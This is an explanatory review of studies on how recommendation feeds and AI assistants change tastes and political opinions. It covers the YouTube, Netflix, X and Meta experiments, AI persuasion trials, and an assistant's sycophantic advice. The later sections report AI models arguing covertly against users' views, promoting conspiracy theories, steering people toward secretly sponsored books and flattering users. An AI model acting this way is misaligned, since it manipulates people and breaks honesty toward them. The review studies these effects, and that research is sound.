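In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender to approximate having no system, and call the changes under it "natural preference shifts". In their simulation, tastes under the random recommender drifted in the opposite direction from tastes under recommenders optimized for engagement. The measured effect of a recommender therefore depends on the baseline. If a taste starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 with an engagement-optimized feed and would have fallen to 0.4 with random items, the feed's effect is 0.2 measured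 from the starting point and 0.3 measured from the random baseline.

### What the main designs can identify

Randomly assigning feeds identifies the average effect of giving some people one feed instead of another while everyone else's feed stays the same. Whether that includes an effect on preferences depends on what researchers measure. Outside researchers have seldom been able to run such experiments without a platform's help. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that open networks such as Bluesky change this by letting independent researchers alter recommenders and moderation tools inside a live service. The results may not carry over to platforms with different users.

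On a smaller scale, recommenders sometimes use random exploration, varying what they show at random to learn more about their users. If the app in the opening example added baking videos at random, keen users would still click on 80% and indifferent users on 20%, however many extra videos they received, and the false effect would disappear. This design measures the effect of a few extra exposures, usually on the next choice. A randomized nudge raises or lowers the share of a whole category for weeks, which is closer to a change of policy.

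Browser extensions let researchers rerank a commercial feed without the company's cooperation. The extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, sends them to a server to be scored and reordered, and passes the new order to the page. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) write in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* that moving posts down is easier than moving them up, because the extension normally receives only posts the platform has already selected. If the platform selects for engagement, researchers may never be able to test less engaging posts. The method also can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

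The largest such experiment so far shows how much work this takes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used an extension to rerank people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the last survey drew 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones, which would tend to shrink the measured effects.

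Without randomization, researchers can look for an abrupt break in a trend. Most confounders, such as a growing interest in politics, change gradually, so if a trend bends abruptly on the day a company replaces a model, the new model is a plausible cause. Qiu and colleagues used this method on ChatGPT conversations, and call the results early-stage evidence because other things can change at the same time. The method estimates the effect of a model update, which may be much smaller than the effect of using an assistant at all.

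### Simulated accounts on YouTube

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combines automated accounts with the viewing histories of real people. Ordinary audits use accounts that follow artificial rules, so they don't show what a real person would have watched, while records of real viewing don't show what would have happened if the person had simply followed the recommendations.

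The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users. Most came from people who watched a lot of far-right content, and 32 were centrist. For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos from the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations by fixed rules. One picked the first video in the sidebar, one picked a random video from the sidebar, and one picked a random video from the homepage.

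On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the real person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. It also grew when the real person had just watched several far-right videos in a row. Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret such bursts as a change in what the user wants, because YouTube did not respond by recommending even more partisan content.

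Another experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user starts watching different videos. Accounts with a far-right history began watching what a centrist user would watch. Far-right videos nearly vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a small share remained on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

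These results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations, at the time of the study, pulled partisan viewers towards ever more extreme videos. They are much weaker evidence about where those viewers' preferences came from, because the experiment covers only how the system responds to a user. Hosseinmardi and colleagues calculate "preference" as the partisanship of what the real person watched minus the partisanship of what the rule-following account watched. But the real person had been using YouTube, perhaps for years, so any taste that earlier recommendations had created would count as the person's own.

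The results apply only to desktop viewing after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which could have affected the recommendations.

### A worked example: Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study by Netflix staff and a paid contractor, tried to separate the effect of recommendations from the demand that would exist anyway. They used 35 days of viewing by about two million US users, with roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. Their choice model gives each title a pull on each user each day:

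pull = A · B + β + ε

A represents the user's current preferences, which the model calculates from everything the user has watched so far. B describes the title, and A · B measures how well the title matches those preferences. β is a bonus that applies only if Netflix recommends the title, and its size depends on the title and its position on the page. ε represents chance. The user picks the option with the strongest pull, which may be watching nothing on Netflix.

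To separate A · B from β, the researchers accounted for the information the recommender had about each user and title. They assumed that the remaining variation in what users saw was random, because the recommender does some random exploration. Since this assumption could be wrong, they checked the model against a real experiment.

The experiment had eight arms with about a million users each and ran for five weeks. In each arm, Netflix recommended one category more often, such as films or unscripted shows, and some other titles less often. The researchers measured where the viewing went. If the titles with fewer recommendations lost 100 viewings and another title gained 12, that title's "diversion ratio" would be 12%. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with those in the experiment. The figures below come from the model, not the experiment.

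Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that a user watches a title when Netflix recommends it to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They split the gap into three parts.

| Part of the gap | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The users Netflix chose were already more likely to watch the title | 51.3% |
| Exposure | A recommendation makes even an average user more likely to watch | 6.8% |
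| Targeting | The chosen users respond more strongly than average users | 41.9% |

The confounding in the opening example is selection. A naive comparison would overstate the effect of the recommendations, because the whole gap is about twice their estimated effect of 48.7%.

The division between exposure and targeting depends heavily on the form of the model. The model gives a title in a given position the same bonus for every user, but that bonus adds more viewings among people who were already more likely to watch it. If the bonus triples the odds of watching, it raises a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000, but a chance of 10 in 1,000 to about 29 in 1,000. The model would count much of that difference as targeting, even though it treats all users as equally suggestible. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their results.

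The selection share may also contain earlier influence. If Netflix recommended a sports documentary last week and the user now wants more sport, the model includes that interest in the user's current preferences. It then counts part of this week's sports viewing as something the user would have done anyway. The study measures how recommendations affect people's choices in the short run, but it can't show how much Netflix helped form their tastes.

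The estimated effect of the current recommender also depends on what it is compared with. According to the model, engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix switched to random recommendations, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it used a standard personalized method from about ten years earlier.

### Questions to ask of any study

- Does it cover the system's effect on users, the users' effect on the system, or both?
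- What determined who saw what? If the system's own predictions did, is there any randomness to separate its effect from prior preference?
- What did the comparison group see, and could that have influenced people too?
- Did the researchers ask people what they wanted, or infer it from clicks? If they inferred it, what choice model did they assume?
- Did both groups use a model trained on shared data, or see posts from the same creators?
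- Did the study last long enough for users, the model and creators to adjust?
- Had the participants already used the system for years, so that their "prior" preferences might include its earlier influence?

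## How much do recommendation feeds change preferences and opinions?

Recommendation feeds clearly affect what people click on and watch. Experiments with real people find much smaller effects on what they like or believe, and several large experiments detected none. These experiments mostly measure one direction of the feedback loop, from the system to its users. The results differ between tastes, political opinions and feelings towards political opponents.

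### Tastes in comics and beliefs about films

Many recommendation algorithms assume that a person's enjoyment of a kind of item stays fixed while the system learns about it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, tested this assumption with comic strips. Participants read 50 strips in under half an hour, ten from each of five series, and rated each strip from 1 to 9. One group of 40 people saw the series in rotation, while another group of 38 read all ten strips from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same strips, so if enjoyment were fixed, their average ratings should have been about the same.

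The group that saw the series in rotation rated the liberal political cartoons 0.57 points higher, the conservative ones 0.45 points higher and the family strip 0.29 points higher. The other two series showed no clear difference. Boredom would explain this, but people who read comics every day rated all five series higher when the strips came in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. Less frequent readers preferred the rotation by 0.55 to 1.48 points. The same sequence of recommendations may therefore bore one user and please another.

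These subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each. The researchers also calculated the uncertainty by resampling individual ratings instead of people. One person's ratings tend to be similar, so the results probably look more precise than they are. The experiment shows that the order of recommendations can affect enjoyment in the moment, but showing a lasting change in taste would require asking people again later.

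*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a much longer experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. The researchers followed 1,006 users over six months. For each user, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three equal groups. The site could recommend films from only the first group. The researchers also surveyed users about films from the first and second groups, which drew attention to films the site couldn't recommend as well as those it could. They neither recommended nor asked about films in the third group.

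By the stricter of two measures, users watched about 1.2% of comparable films in the third group, 1.4% in the group mentioned only in the survey, and 3.2% in the group the site could recommend. Recommendations therefore more than doubled viewing, and most of the increase came from something other than reminding people that a film existed.

The survey also asked people what rating they expected to give a film and how sure they were. On average, a recommendation changed neither answer, though it had a tiny effect on people who were unsure. For a completely unsure user, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved the expected rating about 0.05 stars closer to the site's prediction and lowered uncertainty by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures may understate the true effect because the comparison leaves out people whom the recommendation persuaded to watch the film before the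 next survey.

Believing that a film is good is also different from having a taste for that kind of film. Aridor and colleagues found that recommendations made people much more likely to open a film's details page, so part of the effect came from people looking up more information. They did not test whether people came to like different kinds of film. They found signs that watching a film made people surer about similar ones, which could affect later choices even if tastes stay the same.

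### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a commercial feed can change political opinions. In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered these posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts.

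The researchers worked independently of X and recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. They asked which feed each person already used, randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, on average about seven weeks later.

The study contains two experiments because people started on different feeds. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The rest kept the feed they started with. The table gives the results before statistical adjustment.

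| Outcome at the end | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
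| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved the three opinion measures to the right by roughly five to seven percentage points. The estimates are imprecise. For the Trump question, the data are reasonably compatible with a true effect anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points (the 95% confidence interval). When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Switching the algorithm off produced a change of only 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

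The opinions that changed were mostly about current events. Neither experiment detectably changed party identification or affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinions, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

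### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect partly to accounts that people found through the algorithm and kept following. To check this, they used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts some participants would see in each feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts made up 33.0% of the algorithmic feed, only one point more than in the chronological one.

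People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained nine percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched, an increase of about 60%, so switching back would not have restored what they saw before. This is also a small example of users influencing the system, because the accounts they chose to follow changed what their feeds contained.

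The table fits this explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave similar answers to people who had used it all along, and only those who had stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. But the researchers didn't randomize which accounts people followed, so they can't show that following the new accounts changed anyone's opinions. They also didn't move the newly exposed group back to the chronological feed, which would have directly tested whether the shift lasts.

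The two experiments' results may also differ because they involved different kinds of people. Users who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. The results stayed much the same when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to remove these differences. However, people who deliberately turn off a default algorithm may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting more control, and may react differently when the algorithm comes back.

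About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The results apply to active US users during one summer, and X can change its algorithm at any time. The direction of the shift may also differ in other countries. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes political content that draws engagement, which happened to be more conservative in this setting.

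### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

An earlier experiment by Guess and colleagues, run in partnership with Meta, tested only the removal of an algorithm. For three months around the 2020 US election, some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram got a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, 48.1% of the content they saw came from politically like-minded sources, compared with 53.7% in the algorithmic feed. The share from untrustworthy sources was more than two thirds higher, while uncivil content was almost half as common. Political content also increased on both platforms, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from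 a research institute at George Washington University.

None of this produced a significant change in affective polarization, polarization over issues, political knowledge or turnout.

Two other experiments from the same project changed the content of Facebook feeds. In one, about 23,000 users saw no reshared posts for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In the other, researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither experiment detectably changed polarization.

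A real influence might not have shown up for several reasons. The chronological feed contained less incivility but more untrustworthy content, and the effects could have cancelled out. Participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which could have affected what the friends posted and shared. Participants also moved some of their time from Facebook and Instagram to other platforms with their own recommendation algorithms. Meta helped choose the research questions and methods, which limited the researchers' independence, although the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, considered the studies rigorous.

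### Feelings towards the other party

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only how many hostile political posts people saw, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four.

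The study took place on X in the summer of 2024 and involved 1,256 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. After three days without changes, a browser extension altered some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it took hostile posts that matched the reader's politics from other participants' feeds and inserted them, which increased exposure by 23%.

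People then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in US polarization, but both are only about two points on a hundred-point scale, and the true effects could be close to zero.

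In short surveys inside the feed, anger also fell by about five points out of 100 when participants saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about five when they saw more. Sadness moved in the same directions by about four points. The final survey found no significant effect on emotions, so these changes probably faded quickly. The warmer and colder feelings did appear in that survey, but it took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether they lasted any longer. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

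*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* provides related evidence about Twitter's own ranking.

Users in this study felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets the engagement-based algorithm selected than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. The researchers asked about each tweet separately, so they measured immediate reactions. They say it is unclear whether these reactions last.

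### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. The balanced version offered two recommendations supporting each side, while the slanted version offered three supporting the same side as the video they had just watched. Viewing sessions averaged 23 minutes.

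The researchers measured policy opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations had no detectable effect on most groups. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

The difference between the two versions was modest, however. Slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by six percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Over four choices, that is a quarter to a half of one video per person. The experiments are good evidence that a slightly more one-sided set of recommendations does little in one sitting, but weaker evidence about the effects of a feed that replaces most of what someone watches.

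The starting video had a clearer effect. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With balanced recommendations, the two groups showed no discernible difference.

In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage and couldn't choose what to watch. Some series became steadily more extreme and others stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions. Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased the consumption of balanced news but had no detectable effect on attitudes.

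### Why the political results differ

On Facebook, Instagram and X, removing the algorithm from people who already used it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Opinions changed only when people who had been avoiding X's algorithm started using it. Guess and colleagues did not test this on Meta's platforms, so the experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, and Facebook's algorithm may have influenced users before the experiment began.

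Other experiments compare using a platform with leaving it altogether. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. During the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to lower support for Trump, but that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform also removes posts from every account a person follows, so larger effects would fit the explanation that the algorithm influences people through the accounts they follow, but also the simpler one that social media affects opinions with or without an algorithm.

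The platforms differ too. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, while politics makes up only a small part of what people see on Facebook. A change in ranking may therefore change the political content a person sees much more on X. The timing could also matter, since voters may be harder to persuade in the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

Three months on Meta's platforms produced no detectable change, while one week of reranking on X produced one, so duration alone can't explain the pattern. A more likely reason is the content that changed. Piccardi and colleagues targeted posts that express hostility, and measured hostility. X's own algorithm also added a lot of entertainment, and its political effects were on opinions about the news rather than feelings about the parties.

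### What the experiments could have missed

| Experiment | Comparison | Duration | Main effect on tastes, beliefs or feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (comics) | Series in rotation or in blocks | Under 30 minutes | Up to 0.57 points on a nine-point scale |
| Aridor and colleagues | Films recommended or only mentioned | Six months | No average change in expected ratings |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | Seven weeks | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right |
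| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Meta's algorithms switched off | Three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder, out of 100 |
| Liu and colleagues (YouTube) | Slanted or balanced recommendations | About 23 minutes | Mostly none detected; at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

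By a standard rule, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect that is 2.8 times the standard error, a measure of how imprecise the estimate is. For the combined opinion measure on X, the published results imply that this threshold was about 0.12 standard deviations for switching the algorithm on and 0.06 for switching it off. For feelings towards the other party, the threshold in the reranking experiments was about three degrees. Liu and colleagues estimated their threshold at 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

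Smaller effects could easily have gone undetected. On the individual questions about X, a shift of one or two percentage points would usually have been indistinguishable from chance, although it could matter in a close election. The statistically significant effects on X are close to or below these thresholds, so they may be overestimates, since smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

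Slow changes are even harder to rule out. If a feed moved opinions by 0.05 standard deviations every seven weeks, neither experiment on switching X's algorithm would reliably detect it. If the change continued at that rate, it would reach about 0.37 standard deviations after a year, three times the largest overall shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured.

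## How much do AI assistants change opinions?

A single conversation with an AI assistant that openly argues for a position can move people's political opinions further than weeks or months with a different feed did. Much of that movement fades, and assistants that argue covertly have had far smaller effects on political views. Nearly all of this evidence covers how the system affects its users, which is only one direction of the feedback loop. The experiments on flattering advice go slightly further, because they also recorded how people rated the assistant, and companies can train on such ratings.

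### Open persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI model whose task was to persuade them. Participants did not know which they were talking to. Afterwards, they rated the statement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

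The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second round after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

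| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI models therefore shifted participants' opinions by about 13 points. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

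Much of this advantage comes from speed and length. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did. This is only a correlation, but participants did seem largely unable to tell which claims were false.

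In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the accurate side. However, a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

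*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, reports that earlier research by Hackenburg and colleagues found that fitting arguments to a person's demographics or initial views had only a small effect on persuasion. The choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy mattered more. So an assistant can apparently persuade people well without the personalization that recommender systems depend on.

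*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared persuasion and sycophancy in spoken rather than written conversations, and opinions shifted in every group that talked to an AI model. In the control group, opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.94, so people's answers were otherwise very stable.

### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated the same statements, usually about ten months after the conversation. The effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had only been trying to please the researchers would probably not have kept it up for ten months, so the remaining effect of the AI models suggests that some opinions really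 changed.

In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept fading at that rate, less than 0.1% of it would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14% did. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, but it suggests that most of the effect fades early and a small part lasts much longer.

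Neither follow-up shows what happens when people have such conversations every week. Repetition might renew the effect before it fades, or people might get used to the arguments and stop being swayed by them.

### From opinions to actions

In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1 to divide, and neither effect was detectable.

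Experiments on opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that the fact-filled conversations that change opinions most are less effective at getting people to act.

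Advice can also change what people do without changing most of their beliefs. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) describes an experiment with about 4,000 Americans. Some people received figures on past inflation, some talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes, some did both, and a control group did neither. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. It left their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economics largely unchanged, so a survey of beliefs alone would have missed most of the influence.

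### Quiet influence over weeks

Few people ask a chatbot to talk them out of their politics. A more realistic worry is that an assistant with a slant could change its users' views gradually, through remarks in conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three experiences:

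- eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so
- eight weeks with an unmodified chatbot
- eight weeks with an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

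An effect of 0.034 is also hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were about equal in size and people's opinions before and after correlated at 0.8, the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about 0.07 or more. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against a large shift over eight weeks than against a slow one. If the covert effect were real and kept growing at the same rate, it would take about 85 weeks to match the effect of the open conversation.

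But the open conversation's effect would fade over that time. If it faded as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after ten months, not much more than the covert chatbot's effect after eight weeks. The covert effect might also fade once the arguments stopped, but people who used a slanted assistant every day would keep encountering them.

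The number of people exposed also matters. By Velez and colleagues' figures, covert arguments would move average opinion more than open ones if they reached over 21 times as many people. A popular assistant with a consistent slant could reach that many, although a shift of one point would still be small.

The effect may have been small because the chatbot had to slip its arguments into other conversations, which weakened them. Or the topic may have come up so rarely that people saw few arguments. In that case, a chatbot might have more influence on a subject its users discuss every day. The experiment also pushed people away from their existing view on one policy. It did not test an assistant that gradually confirms what people already think, or one that shapes their views on subjects they have never considered.

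A slant that nobody intended may have even less effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that researchers told to argue for a side with models that gave information and kept whatever political lean they already had. The models told to argue persuaded people, but the others had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

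These findings fit Tadepalli's (2026) argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the outside world. That argument is weaker for gradual influence, which would be hard to notice without a randomized comparison.

Hidden influence seems to work much better on shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, using either a traditional search engine or an AI assistant. They didn't know that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book nearly three times as often when the assistant tried to persuade them as when the search engine promoted it. Someone browsing for a book may have no firm view to overcome and has asked for a recommendation, whereas the participants in the political experiment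 already had an opinion and had not asked anyone to change it. The book choices were real, but they don't show that people's taste in books changed.

### Help with writing

An assistant can also influence people by suggesting what they should write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested text for or against social media. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards the side its suggestions supported.

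The posts alone would be weak evidence that people changed their minds, since people in a hurry may accept a sentence they only half agree with. The survey is better evidence, but people took it right after writing and may have wanted their answers to match their posts. The experiment also can't show how they would have answered a month later.

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, in which an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions on several social issues. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people did not notice the bias. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so the act of writing with them seems to have mattered too. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the effect.

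Warnings may work better in conversation than with writing suggestions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that preparing people for a persuasive chatbot gave them some protection. One possible reason is that people can recognize a chatbot's argument as someone else's and look for flaws in it, whereas a writer who accepts a suggested sentence has made it part of their own argument.

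Writing help also affects the slowest route in the feedback loop, in which text that people publish becomes training data for later models. A slanted post would remain online even if the writer's opinion soon reverted. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts and found, reassuringly, that talking to a model that argued against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on the posts, while talking to one that argued for it had little effect.

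### Advice that takes the user's side

Most people who ask for advice about an argument with a friend want to hear that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an assistant tells them so. They first compared 11 AI models with human advice-givers. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

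Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on the effects of such answers. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict and an AI response that either supported the person asking or agreed with the forum that this person was wrong. They answered as if they were that person. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half used a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest used one that the researchers had made less agreeable.

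| Rating from 1 to 7 | Difference with flattering advice, imagined conflict | Difference with flattering advice, own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, where they knew more about the situation than the chatbot did, but one conversation still made a difference of a full point on a seven-point scale. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants, and reports the same pattern.

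All of these measures come from questions that participants answered right after the advice. Cheng and colleagues did not track who later apologized. They also compared a more agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, so part of the gap could come from the less agreeable one making people doubt themselves.

In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI model either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that they could make people more confident. Personal disputes may differ from politics, because people often have firm political views already, whereas Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in which people could still change their minds.

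### Why flattering advice can feed back into training

In both experiments, people rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. If a company trains an assistant on ratings like these, the training will favour flattery, even though the raters have become less willing to make peace with their friends.

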